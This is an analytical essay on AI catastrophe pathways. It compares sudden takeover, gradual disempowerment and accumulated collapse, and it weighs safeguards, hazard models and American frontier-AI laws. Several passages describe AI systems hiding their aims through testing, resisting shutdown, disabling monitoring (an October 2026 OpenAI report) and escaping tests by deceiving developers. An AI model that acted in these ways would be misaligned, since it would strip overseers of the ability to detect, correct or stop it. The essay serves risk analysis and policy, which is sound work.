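A lack of protest would be weak evidence either way, because people may stay at home when they are content or when they are under close surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's role in lobbying and the complexity of legislation, which roughly indicates whether citizens can still understand it. Jedlička's argument would be weaker if large movements against AI arose in several countries and none of them changed how quickly firms and governments adopted AI.

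A long record of corrected mistakes should reassure someone who expects a sudden takeover much less than someone who expects gradual decline, because a misaligned system might still be waiting for its chance. Who discovers a failure, and how soon, is more informative. The July intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not say publicly that its models were responsible until days later. California sued four months after that, which is quick for a lawsuit but too slow to stop a takeover that lasts a week.

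A sudden takeover would be less worrying if developers regularly caught AI systems' hidden misconduct before it harmed outsiders, and could still shut down a very capable system that resisted. It would be much more worrying after even one case in which a system hid its aims throughout testing and then kept its operators from stopping it, even if they later regained control.

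## Whether one causal model can hold both views

A person can consistently believe that AI might seize power in a single week and that people might lose their influence gradually, over fifty years. The two views conflict only when their holders claim more than this. For example, the risk of a given kind of catastrophe over a given period cannot be both mostly sudden and mostly gradual. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence to AI systems that do exactly what their owners want, which conflicts with the claim that solving alignment would remove nearly all the danger.

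Some of the confusion comes from the word "risk". Kasirzadeh distinguishes four uses of it: an unwanted event, the cause of the event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its harm. She mostly uses it for causes, and in that sense her hypothesis adds a pathway without removing any others. But if forecasters ask which catastrophe will come first, the probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, so a higher figure for one leaves less for the rest.

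In 2021 Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among possible causes. On average the researchers gave 16 per cent to takeover by a superintelligence that gains its abilities rapidly, 18 per cent to Christiano's "whimper" and 16 per cent to his "bang". They gave 26 per cent to war and misuse and 25 per cent to other causes, some of which were variants of the takeover scenarios. The survey records views from 2021, and AI has changed enormously since then, but it suggests that these researchers already took both sudden and gradual scenarios seriously and gave neither a majority of the probability.

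### Which assumptions vary independently

A classification, also from 2021, sorts seven takeover scenarios by speed, the number of AI systems that take over, and the type of misalignment. In outer misalignment, developers train a system towards the wrong target, such as less reported crime instead of less crime. In inner misalignment, the system learns a goal other than its training target, such as avoiding shutdown, because pursuing that goal also led to good results in training.

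The speed of AI progress and the number of AI systems involved can vary separately, and writers have described all four combinations. One system improves very quickly in the paperclip story, and many do in Critch's accelerated story of automated companies. Christiano's scenarios involve many systems and steadier progress. In a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, progress has no sudden jump, but one AI obtains more computing power than its rivals, improves itself faster and eventually becomes strong enough to defeat everyone. Either type of misalignment could lead to a takeover, and which type caused it would probably matter little to people once the takeover had succeeded.

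Speed still affects how likely some of the other assumptions are. If AI does a century of research in a year, a laboratory that is one year ahead has in effect a hundred-year lead, which favours takeover by a single system. This advantage would disappear if everything else sped up equally, including the rate at which rivals copy new methods, because a one-year lead would then be as hard to get as a hundred-year lead is today. But copying depends partly on people and companies, which AI will probably speed up less than research. A fast takeoff therefore probably favours a single winner, though nobody knows by how much.

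Fast and slow scenarios also need different assumptions. In a fast scenario, the system must be capable enough to overpower everyone after starting with almost nothing, but people need to make only one or two serious mistakes. In a slow scenario, the systems can be weaker because people have already given them factories, money and weapons. Anyone proposing a slow scenario has to explain why people keep handing these over for years after things start to go wrong, and the usual explanation is competition.

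A slow takeover is also most likely if misalignment is moderately hard to correct, so that small fixes work on weak systems, people become confident and delegate more, and the same fixes then fail on stronger systems. There is no catastrophe if small fixes always work, and people will probably stop using the systems if fixes never work and failures keep happening in public. The difficulty of correction matters little in a fast takeoff because there is no time for repeated attempts.

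All seven scenarios involve misaligned systems. To include the gradual views, the classification would need another category for systems that do what their owners want. The gradual accounts also assume uninterrupted progress, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises. By contrast, a sudden takeover needs progress only until one system or group of systems is strong enough to win.

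### A test of distinctness

Two stories can differ in their details and still describe the same pathway. Takeover by drones and takeover by virus are the same kind of risk if the same misaligned system could use either. A more useful test than comparing details is whether some intervention would block one pathway and leave the other open. A permanent ban on all AI would block every pathway, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

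The interventions in this table are ideals that nobody knows how to achieve in full. Their only purpose here is to separate the pathways:

| Ideal intervention | Takeover from a laboratory | Takeover after long delegation | Collapse through accumulated harm | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI system has the goals its developers intended | Blocked | Blocked | Open | Open, though critics disagree |
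| AI never becomes more capable than the best people | Blocked | Open, but harder | Open | Open |
| People keep control of the army, the economy and the state | Open | Blocked | Open | Blocked |
| Societies repair AI-caused damage as fast as it arrives | Open | Open | Blocked | Open |

No two columns are the same, so these are four pathways under the test. The two gradual views differ from each other as well as from the takeovers, since a society that repairs every blackout and exposes every faked video could still stop needing its citizens. The test matters in practice because governments could concentrate on takeovers alone if every measure that prevented them also prevented gradual decline.

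The most disputed entry is the effect of alignment on gradual disempowerment. Critics of Kulveit and colleagues argue that people with loyal AI systems would always use them to keep their power. If so, alignment would block gradual disempowerment too. The accumulative hypothesis would still be distinct, because criminals and hostile states could do harm with AI systems loyal to them.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses similar reasoning in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. In the model, humanity survives if any one of four things happens: AI reaches a technical limit before it becomes dangerous, societies ban it, powerful AI has harmless goals, or safety measures work perfectly. Vredenburgh replies that a technical limit would not remove accumulative risk, because organisations could still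 build existing AI into banks, governments and armies until the whole system became fragile.

Vredenburgh compares decisive risk to nuclear war and accumulative risk to a financial crisis. A few leaders with central control of the weapons could start a nuclear war, whereas no single bank creates a financial crisis. Decades of deregulation led banks to hold less cash, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the early shortages caused no failures that might have prompted stricter rules. A serious AI accident might persuade the public to support a ban in time to prevent a decisive catastrophe. An accumulative catastrophe may give no such warning, because the system absorbs each shock until it is close to collapse.

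### Shared causes and cross-links

Pathways that pass this test can still share causes. Competition gives laboratories a reason to build stronger AI, and gives firms and governments a reason to delegate more work to it. This delegation gives a misaligned system access it would otherwise have to seize. It also makes workers and taxpayers less necessary, and can put the same software in so many places that one fault spreads widely.

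After that the chains separate. A takeover also requires systems that have the wrong goals and are strong enough to win. Gradual disempowerment requires that institutions stop depending on people and that every attempt to reverse this fails. A collapse through accumulated harm requires damage to arrive faster than societies repair it, then a trigger, and then something that prevents rebuilding. Evidence for a shared cause supports all the chains a little, but it cannot establish the later links in any of them. Sienicki and Sienicki add that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that pathway, but people must check the alternative routes before claiming that total risk has fallen.

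A common model also needs links between pathways, because events on one can change the chances of another. Weakened governments are worse at detecting and stopping a takeover. An economic collapse could make a takeover less likely by closing the factories that supply AI chips. A failed takeover might frighten people into taking back control from AI, which would slow gradual disempowerment. Small disasters could lower the risk by teaching people to be careful, or raise it by leaving them less able to respond to the next disaster.

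Luuk gives a theoretical reason to expect a link from delegation to takeover. Luuk treats a system's effect on the world as the sum of three parts. The first requires intelligence, knowledge and control. The second requires only knowledge and control, as when someone of ordinary ability follows a good procedure. The third requires only control. Because every part requires control, a system with authority over a power grid could do great damage without being especially intelligent. Luuk supports the scheme with plausibility arguments rather than measurements, but authority seems bound to matter.

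A simple calculation illustrates the link. Its numbers, like all the others about catastrophes in this section, are invented. Suppose that AI capability starts at zero and grows by 10 points a year, and that a takeover becomes possible when it reaches a barrier of 100. That takes 10 years. Now suppose that delegation lowers the barrier by 5 points a year. After t years, capability is 10t and the barrier is 100 − 5t, so a takeover becomes possible after about 6.7 years, when capability is only about 67.

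The effect of delegation depends on how fast capability grows:

| Growth in capability per year | Years until takeover is possible, fixed barrier | Years until takeover is possible, barrier falling by 5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 14.3 |

If capability grows very fast, delegation hardly changes the date when takeover becomes possible, but it closes most of the gap between capability and the barrier when growth is slow. In the bottom row, capability has risen by only 29 points when takeover becomes possible, while the barrier has fallen by 71. The takeover could still happen in a single night. Someone who believes that AI will improve slowly therefore has more reason to worry about delegation, even if sudden takeover is the only catastrophe they fear.

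Delegation can also make capability grow faster. If handing research to AI raised that growth from 10 points a year to 15, while other delegation continued to lower the barrier by 5 points a year, a takeover would become possible after five years. People can raise the barrier by improving their defences. If capability grows by the original 10 points a year, and defences add 10 points a year to the barrier while delegation removes 5, capability takes 20 years to catch up. It never catches up if the barrier rises by a net 10 points a year or more.

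The example leaves out the system's goals, and a system that shares its developers' aims would not attempt a takeover however low the barrier fell. The example also puts capability and the barrier on one scale. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar comparison between AI's capabilities and society's means of controlling them, but stress that neither has an agreed measure. Nobody knows how high a real barrier would be. A would-be conqueror may not need to start with a large share of the world's resources. Hitler had almost none in 1920 and controlled much of Europe twenty years later, partly because German leaders had appointed him to office.

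### When one catastrophe comes first

Two pathways can also affect each other's probability without any causal link, because a catastrophe that comes first prevents the other from happening. Suppose that each year brings a 2 per cent chance of a sudden catastrophe and a 1 per cent chance that a gradual loss of influence becomes permanent. Statisticians call such yearly chances hazards. The chance of avoiding both for 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 per cent. The remaining 46 per cent divides two to one between sudden and gradual catastrophes. Changing the hazards gives these results:

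| Yearly hazards | Sudden catastrophe within 20 years | Gradual catastrophe within 20 years | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden 2%, gradual 1% | 30% | 15% | 46% |
| Sudden removed, gradual 1% | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| Sudden 2%, gradual removed | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| Both halved | 17% | 9% | 26% |
| Sudden removed, gradual doubled to 2% | 0% | 33% | 33% |

(Rounding explains why some rows do not add up exactly.)

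Removing the sudden hazard raises the chance of a gradual catastrophe from 15 to 18 per cent, although the process of gradual decline is unchanged. The chance rises because some futures that would have ended in a takeover now last long enough for the decline to finish. The total chance of catastrophe still falls a great deal, so the increase is not an argument against preventing takeovers.

A causal link could make a much larger difference. If reliable AI led people to delegate more, and this doubled the gradual hazard, removing the sudden hazard would reduce the total only from 46 to 33 per cent. Easing competition enough to halve both hazards would then reduce it further. The better policy depends on the strength of the link as well as the size of each hazard.

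Forecasters who disagree only about takeovers can also appear to disagree about gradual decline. Suppose Anna and Ben both put the gradual hazard at 1 per cent a year, but Anna puts the sudden hazard at 10 per cent and Ben puts it at 0.1 per cent. Over 20 years, Anna should put the probability of a gradual catastrophe at about 8 per cent and Ben at about 18 per cent. Anna will say that most of the risk is sudden and Ben will say that most of it is gradual, although they agree on how fast societies are losing control.

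Which risk is larger also depends on the length of the forecast. Suppose that the sudden hazard is always 2 per cent a year, while the gradual hazard is zero for 20 years and 8 per cent a year after that. Any catastrophe in the first 20 years would be sudden, but over the whole future there is about a 53 per cent chance that the catastrophe that eventually happens is gradual. Both views can therefore be right about which risk is larger if one covers the next two decades and the other covers the whole future.

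Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total in another way, which separates a disaster from its permanence. In simplified notation:

existential risk = p × (1 − Q) + g

The probability of a permanent outcome is p(1 − Q) + g, where p is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome after such a catastrophe, and g is the probability of a permanent outcome without one. Gradual disempowerment that involves no such catastrophe is part of g. The two terms can be added because they cover separate outcomes, even if competition between AI companies contributes to both.

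The formula also helps to avoid a mistake in judging safety measures. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, of which 20 contain a catastrophe and 16 of those 20 end in recovery. A new safeguard prevents 12 of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the permanent ones. Seven catastrophes remain, and people recover from four of them. The number of futures with a permanent catastrophe has fallen from four to three, but the chance of recovery after a catastrophe has also fallen, from 80 to 57 per cent, which could be mistaken for a loss of resilience.

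### What Kasirzadeh's paper reconciles

According to the abstract of Kasirzadeh's paper, the accumulative view "can reconcile seemingly incompatible perspectives on AI risks". The perspectives it tries to reconcile are mainly those of researchers who study social harms, such as surveillance and disinformation, and researchers who study existential risk. Most of the paper contrasts the pathways to sudden and gradual catastrophe rather than combining them in one account.

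Kasirzadeh describes a "risk fragmentation problem", in which governments and companies keep separate lists of social, catastrophic, extreme and existential risks, and nobody watches for dangers that build up across them. Because the accumulative hypothesis connects these risks, she calls a strict separation between social and existential risks "epistemically unsound".

Kasirzadeh keeps the two pathways to catastrophe separate. After setting out how they differ in source, spread and development, she concludes that they work through "fundamentally different causal mechanisms". She draws them in separate diagrams and recommends different but complementary forms of oversight. Complementary oversight doesn't require a shared cause, so her position is consistent. But she doesn't develop the possibility that accumulated damage makes a takeover easier. She does mention formal modelling of how risks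 interact as future work, and allows that other pathways may exist.

Kasirzadeh's proposal that researchers give "equal attention" to the way social harms become existential ones needs more support. It would make sense if the two pathways were about equally likely and research could reduce both by similar amounts. She estimates neither the likelihoods nor the reductions, and she says the field needs new methods to quantify accumulative risk. The hypothesis has received too little attention, which is a good reason for more research but doesn't show how much more.

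A causal model also reconciles the two research communities only in part, because it can show that they study connected problems but cannot settle what they should value. Someone who studies discrimination may think it matters even if it does not contribute to the end of civilisation. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that part of the split comes from worldviews such as longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

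### How much a common model could predict

A causal model with enough links can fit any outcome. If it allows small disasters to make people either more careful or more vulnerable, it fits both a ban on AI and a collapse. The model can predict an outcome only if it specifies the direction and rough strength of each link.

Researchers could test the link from delegation to takeover in a closed simulation of a company. They would give AI models of varying ability different levels of access at the start, and record the weakest model that took control at each level. If extra access made no difference, the earlier calculation would be wrong to assume a falling barrier. If it made a large difference, researchers would have a first estimate of how much ability a given amount of access can replace. Until someone runs such tests, the common model is mainly a checklist that two people who disagree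 about the ending can use to find the link that one of them considers implausible.

Another difficulty is that writers sort the same events into different categories. Vredenburgh uses nuclear war as the standard example of decisive risk, whereas Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative hypothesis to the build-up of nuclear weapons, in which each new weapon slightly raises the danger. Both comparisons are reasonable, because a nuclear war would be sudden and the arsenals took decades to build. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists both decisive and accumulative risks as "systemic", but places the treacherous turn under misalignment.

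Chin (2025) makes a more detailed comparison in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, which classifies six risks on seven dimensions and gives a flowchart for each risk. In a sudden loss of control, a single AI acts competently and the causes follow one another in a line. In a gradual loss, many systems interact without anyone intending the result, and small causes can have large effects. Chin uses the flowcharts to identify places to intervene, which are mainly in the AI's development for a sudden loss and mainly in its later use in society for a gradual one.

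Chin's category of gradual loss combines two pathways that the test above separates. Chin takes its definition from Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis but bases its flowchart on a scenario of gradual disempowerment. Some of the other classifications are also doubtful. Chin calls the AI's competence "variable" in the discussion of gradual loss but "competent" in the summary table. Chin also classifies the reach of both sudden and gradual loss as "internalized", meaning that the harm falls mostly on those directly involved, although the sudden scenario ends in human extinction. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective and that each flowchart shows only one possible scenario.

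Chin's historical examples also overlap more than the categories they illustrate. The example of sudden loss is the 1973 military coup in Chile. The army could overthrow the elected government because the state had armed it and relied on it, which is a form of delegation. The example of gradual loss is the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and recovered within half an hour. Trading firms had spent years automating, but the crash was sudden. Each case has a slow stage and a fast one, and the cases differ mainly in whether anyone intended the result.

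The risk of a sudden catastrophe can also build up gradually through many small decisions. Vredenburgh discusses this in relation to the precautionary principle, under which, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies that carry a significant chance of very serious harm. Suppose that each new AI model adds a 0.1 per cent chance of a takeover, and that a regulator rejects any proposal with a risk above 1 per cent. The regulator would approve each model individually, but after 50 models the combined risk would be about 4.9 per cent. The principle would support caution if the regulator assessed all 50 releases together, but it doesn't specify whether to do so.

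Overlaps of this kind make whole stories hard to label, but they cause fewer problems for a model made of links, since the same link can belong to several stories. The lack of reliable probabilities is a more serious problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the probability of an AI catastrophe into four components and calls estimating them "daunting". It lists expert guesses that run from zero (Yann LeCun) through about 50 per cent (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). It builds illustrative scenarios to match these guesses but does not make a prediction. Chin assigns no probabilities either, and Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers in their formula.

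So nobody can measure whether most of the risk is sudden or gradual. The examples still support some conclusions that are useful for planning and don't depend on exact values. A falling barrier always brings a takeover closer if capability grows at the same rate, and removing one hazard always leaves more time for the other to occur.

### What people disagree about

The reasons experts disagree about AI risk in general may help explain the split between these two views. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and those who knew least about them were the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, but people who find the danger implausible also have less reason to read about it.

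Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find the exact premises on which people part ways. They used several AI models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview series, released between 2018 and March 2026. For existential risk they compared 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones, looked for incompatible premises in each pair, and identified the "root" disagreements, which do not simply follow from others. They did the same for the effect of AI on jobs:

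| Type of root disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 37.8% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 47.8% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 7.5% |
| What is desirable | 11.1% | 6.7% |

Disagreements about definitions account for the rest. Claims about present facts made up nearly 39 per cent of the premises but caused a much smaller share of the disagreement about existential risk. The dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy is typical. Both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and good AI systems to counter harmful ones. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and failures that allow no second chance. They therefore disagree largely about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, and the sudden and gradual views differ on the same questions.

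The study is limited as evidence about those views. It compares optimists with pessimists on one podcast, not people who agree that AI is dangerous but expect different catastrophes. It also analyses what guests said, which may differ from what persuaded them. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but that review did not cover the later classification of disagreements.

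The debate about jobs is closer to the gradual view, and nearly half of its root disagreements were about forecasts, mostly whether new jobs will replace lost ones as they did in the past. If the same pattern holds here, experiments on AI systems could settle part of the dispute about takeovers fairly soon. Settling the dispute about gradual disempowerment would depend more on how employment, taxes and political power change over the coming years, and people may have delegated a great deal to AI by the time those changes are clear.

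## Which safeguards act on which pathway

The earlier test of distinctness used ideal interventions, each of which would block at least one pathway completely. Real safeguards only weaken a link, and some weaken links in several pathways. The ratings below are judgements about causes, because nobody has measured how much any of these measures reduces the risk:

| Safeguard | Sudden takeover | Accumulated collapse | Gradual disempowerment |
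|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Strong: removes the goals that lead to a takeover | Weak: prevents some accidents but not misuse | Disputed: people may or may not use loyal AI to keep their power |
| Oversight of frontier development | Strong: can stop a dangerous system before anyone uses it | Weak: ordinary AI causes most of the harm | Weak: delays the replacement of people |
| Incident reporting | Partial: reveals early failures, but not a system that is waiting | Partial: reveals a build-up if someone adds up the reports | Very weak: successful automation produces no incidents |
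| Limits on AI authority over critical systems | Partial: a system has to steal the access it needs | Partial: a fault in one system spreads less easily | Partial: the state still needs people |
| Stronger infrastructure | Weak: makes some key systems harder to seize | Strong: shocks do less damage and repairs are quicker | None |
| Payments that protect income | None | Partial: reduces hardship and unrest | Mixed: people can buy what they need but depend on the state |
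| Protection of people's political say | Weak: voters can demand stricter rules | Partial: governments have more reason to repair damage | Strong: people can reverse a loss of influence |

Alignment research acts mainly on takeovers. It does less against misuse, because criminals can still do damage with an AI that obeys them perfectly. Its effect on gradual disempowerment depends on whether the objection is right that people with loyal AI would use it to stay in charge.

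Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary testing already catches many misaligned systems. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. This is a good answer to the fear of an AI that takes orders too literally, but not to the fear of one that behaves well until it can take over. For the second case, they rely on developers detecting the deception, both by using better AI and by examining the system's internals. They accept that how much the internals reveal depends on how much developers invest in learning to read them.

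Incident reporting helps people see where to act, though it doesn't break any link in a causal pathway by itself. It works poorly against gradual disempowerment because a ministry that successfully replaces its officials with AI has no incident to report.

Limits on AI authority are the only measure in the table with at least a partial effect on all three pathways. If a law required human engineers to approve any shutdown of the power grid, a hostile system would have to deceive or bypass them, a faulty one could not black out a region on its own, and the state would still depend on people who could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AI ownership of assets. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to get round a limit when more value is lost by obeying it. An engineer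 who approves 500 AI decisions a day may also satisfy the law without having any real control over those decisions.

Spare transformers, isolated backups and manual controls make infrastructure stronger, so it takes a larger shock to cause a collapse. However, they do not help citizens whose votes no longer matter.

The effect of a tax on AI profits depends on how the government spends the money. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using it both to redistribute income and to subsidise human participation in key sectors. The subsidy would mean that some institutions still need people, while redistribution alone would leave people dependent on the state. To protect people's political influence, they propose faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI output that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for each person's interests. The delegates would have to be reliably loyal,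 so they would also require alignment research. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a compelling picture of how very capable AI and human influence could coexist.

### Kasirzadeh's two tiers

Kasirzadeh recommends different oversight for each type of risk. For a sudden catastrophe, she wants central control similar to nuclear non-proliferation rules, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. A disaster that spreads everywhere quickly leaves no time for dozens of agencies to consult one another.

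For accumulating harm, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. She compares them to financial regulators, who look for risks to the whole banking system as well as to single banks. Her tiered framework combines this network with central oversight of advanced AI development and builds on existing institutions.

Sharing records of failures matters because a problem can be small in every sector but large overall. Suppose five regulators, for hospitals, banks, power, transport and courts, each investigate an AI model only after it causes ten failures in their sector in a year. If the same model causes six failures in each sector, none of them investigates, despite 30 failures in total. A shared register would show that one model caused all 30.

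Financial regulators can add up banks' debts because they are all sums of money, but a faked video, a hospital failure and a thousand lost jobs have no common unit. Kasirzadeh suggests setting thresholds from risk assessments, historical cases and expert opinion, and updating them as conditions change, but she proposes no values. Her network would also need the authority to act on a warning, and she does not describe that authority in detail.

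Her two tiers leave much of gradual disempowerment uncovered unless the sector bodies track both disruptions and quantities such as the share of major decisions that AI makes.

### What the two camps agree on

The joint statement in which the authors of *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor published their shared forecasts also sets out six points of agreement on policy. According to Asterisk, both camps hold that:

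- Alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- Current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test their systems during and after training, and whistleblowers and outside researchers need better legal protection.
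- Governments need enough technical expertise to follow the industry.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, though nobody should force it into everything as fast as possible.
- A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

Most of these points mainly address takeovers. The point about critical systems also applies to the other two pathways, but none of the six directly protects people's income or political influence. Elsewhere, Narayanan and Kapoor support stronger safety nets. They also consider inequality, lost trust and the erosion of democracy more important than takeovers if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They say this focus roughly matches Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, except that they think such harms are unlikely to be existential.

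The two camps disagree about how fully alignment must be solved. Narayanan and Kapoor consider alignment helpful but expect other controls, such as restricted access and human approval, to help manage the danger. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agree about weaker systems, but they think solving alignment is extremely important for strong AGI because they expect every other control to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

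In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its own agents had been able to disable monitoring. Those agents were far from superhuman in general, so the report gives some support to the second view. But the company found out, so the case doesn't show that controls must fail. A better test would place increasingly capable models under the same restrictions and measure how often each gets past them.

The agreement about critical systems may also be temporary. *AI 2027* says it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI once developers have rigorously shown that it is aligned or adequately controlled. This condition addresses the risk of a takeover but not of gradual disempowerment.

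### Restriction against resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit how many people or organisations can have powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such policies are appealing if superintelligence is the danger, because a government can watch a few laboratories more easily than thousands.

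The first objection to restricting AI models is that it creates single points of failure. If most hospitals and banks rely on the same few models, one flaw affects them all, just as computer worms once spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. The theft of a model could also defeat the policy at once. Restriction also concentrates power among fewer developers and leaves fewer researchers with the access they need to study safety.

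Their second objection is that restriction doesn't last. Nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that rivals can match the leading models within months. They would rather spend the effort on defences across society, such as testing the networks of schools and power companies, paying people who report software flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

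They accept that restricting access might help in the short run. How much it helps depends on what defenders do with the time. If hospitals need 18 months to fix the flaws a new model can find, and the restriction lasts six months, they are exposed for a year. If better funding cuts the repairs to six months, the same restriction protects them throughout. Restricting access and strengthening defences can therefore support each other against misuse.

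A takeover is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to address, because better-defended hospitals would not stop a system that can defeat every defence. They acknowledge that promoting competition and open models could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Restrictions are sometimes easier to reverse. In one of their examples, the United States restricted encryption software, then rolled back the limits after court rulings and executive action. They also give a counterexample, the growth of FBI surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite.

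The *AI 2027* team has responded to the worry about concentrated power with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal under which neither country has to fear that the other is cutting corners. The proposal would also force laboratories to be more open and would spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

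This reply distinguishes restricting how capable anyone's AI may become from restricting how many organisations may build it. A limit on capability could in principle leave many developers working below it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to enforcement still applies, because inspectors must watch more places as training gets cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask supporters of strong intervention to say where it would stop, for instance whether governments would approve every new model or restrict the movement of researchers. Two governments able to inspect all advanced AI research would also hold a great deal of power.

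Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in August 2026, tries to combine the approaches. It supports both resilience and technology for verifying agreements between countries that distrust each other. But it also recommends extending the American lead over China to gain time, which could intensify the competition that drives all these pathways.

Plan A could prevent a takeover and still leave people exposed to gradual disempowerment. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plan is meant to spread the technology's power widely and keep the changes reversible, and these provisions would have to replace the bargaining power people now get from work.

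### Adoption against dependence

Wide use of AI can strengthen a society's defences. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone could download them. Attackers used these tools, but defenders, with deeper access to their own systems, often gained more. The joint statement makes a similar case for deploying AI, and adds that people learn AI's weaknesses by using it.

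On the gradual views, using AI for defence may make some failures worse. A hospital that relies on AI for its security may dismiss the staff who understood the network, and its next failure will then last longer. Defences put in place in a hurry can also cause failures directly, as in the NSA's outage.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that refusing AI doesn't keep people in control either. Many people already ask chatbots about tax and welfare rules because the rules are complicated and governments offer no such service. If public agencies adopt AI too slowly, private companies end up doing basic government work with less accountability. They also warn against moving too fast, citing a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

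Much of this conflict depends on what organisations give up when they adopt AI. A hospital that uses AI to search its network for flaws, but keeps enough staff to run the network for a week without it, gains a defence and can still stop using the AI. A regulator could test this by requiring regular drills with the AI switched off. Kulveit and colleagues list the difference between AI that helps people and AI that displaces their influence as an open research question. Drills would answer only the practical part of that question, because a hospital could pass every one even if its managers never overruled the AI's advice.

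### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from AI they use internally. These summaries are relevant to takeovers because an intelligence explosion would probably begin inside a laboratory.

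| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| State's first yearly summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

The California column follows the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The New York deadlines come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the signing dates. The Illinois reporting deadline and summary date come from a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates the governor's signature.

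Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the bill, auditors can read passages a company has redacted from its published documents, and the company cannot make payment depend on the result. But the audit checks whether a company complies with a framework it wrote itself, so a company with a weak framework could comply fully.

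None of the three laws requires anyone to track cumulative effects. The three texts define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted Illinois law closely follows the definitions in the other two. Suppose unrelated criminals use AI to steal $5 million from each of 400 hospitals in a year. The thefts total $2 billion, twice the threshold, but each theft is far below it.

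The list of incidents that companies must report is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent escaped a test and broke into another company's network without hurting anyone, the incident would have to qualify in some other way, for example because the agent deceived its developer to evade monitoring. Such deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Reporting deception is still useful against takeovers, because it can reveal a dangerous system before it harms anyone.

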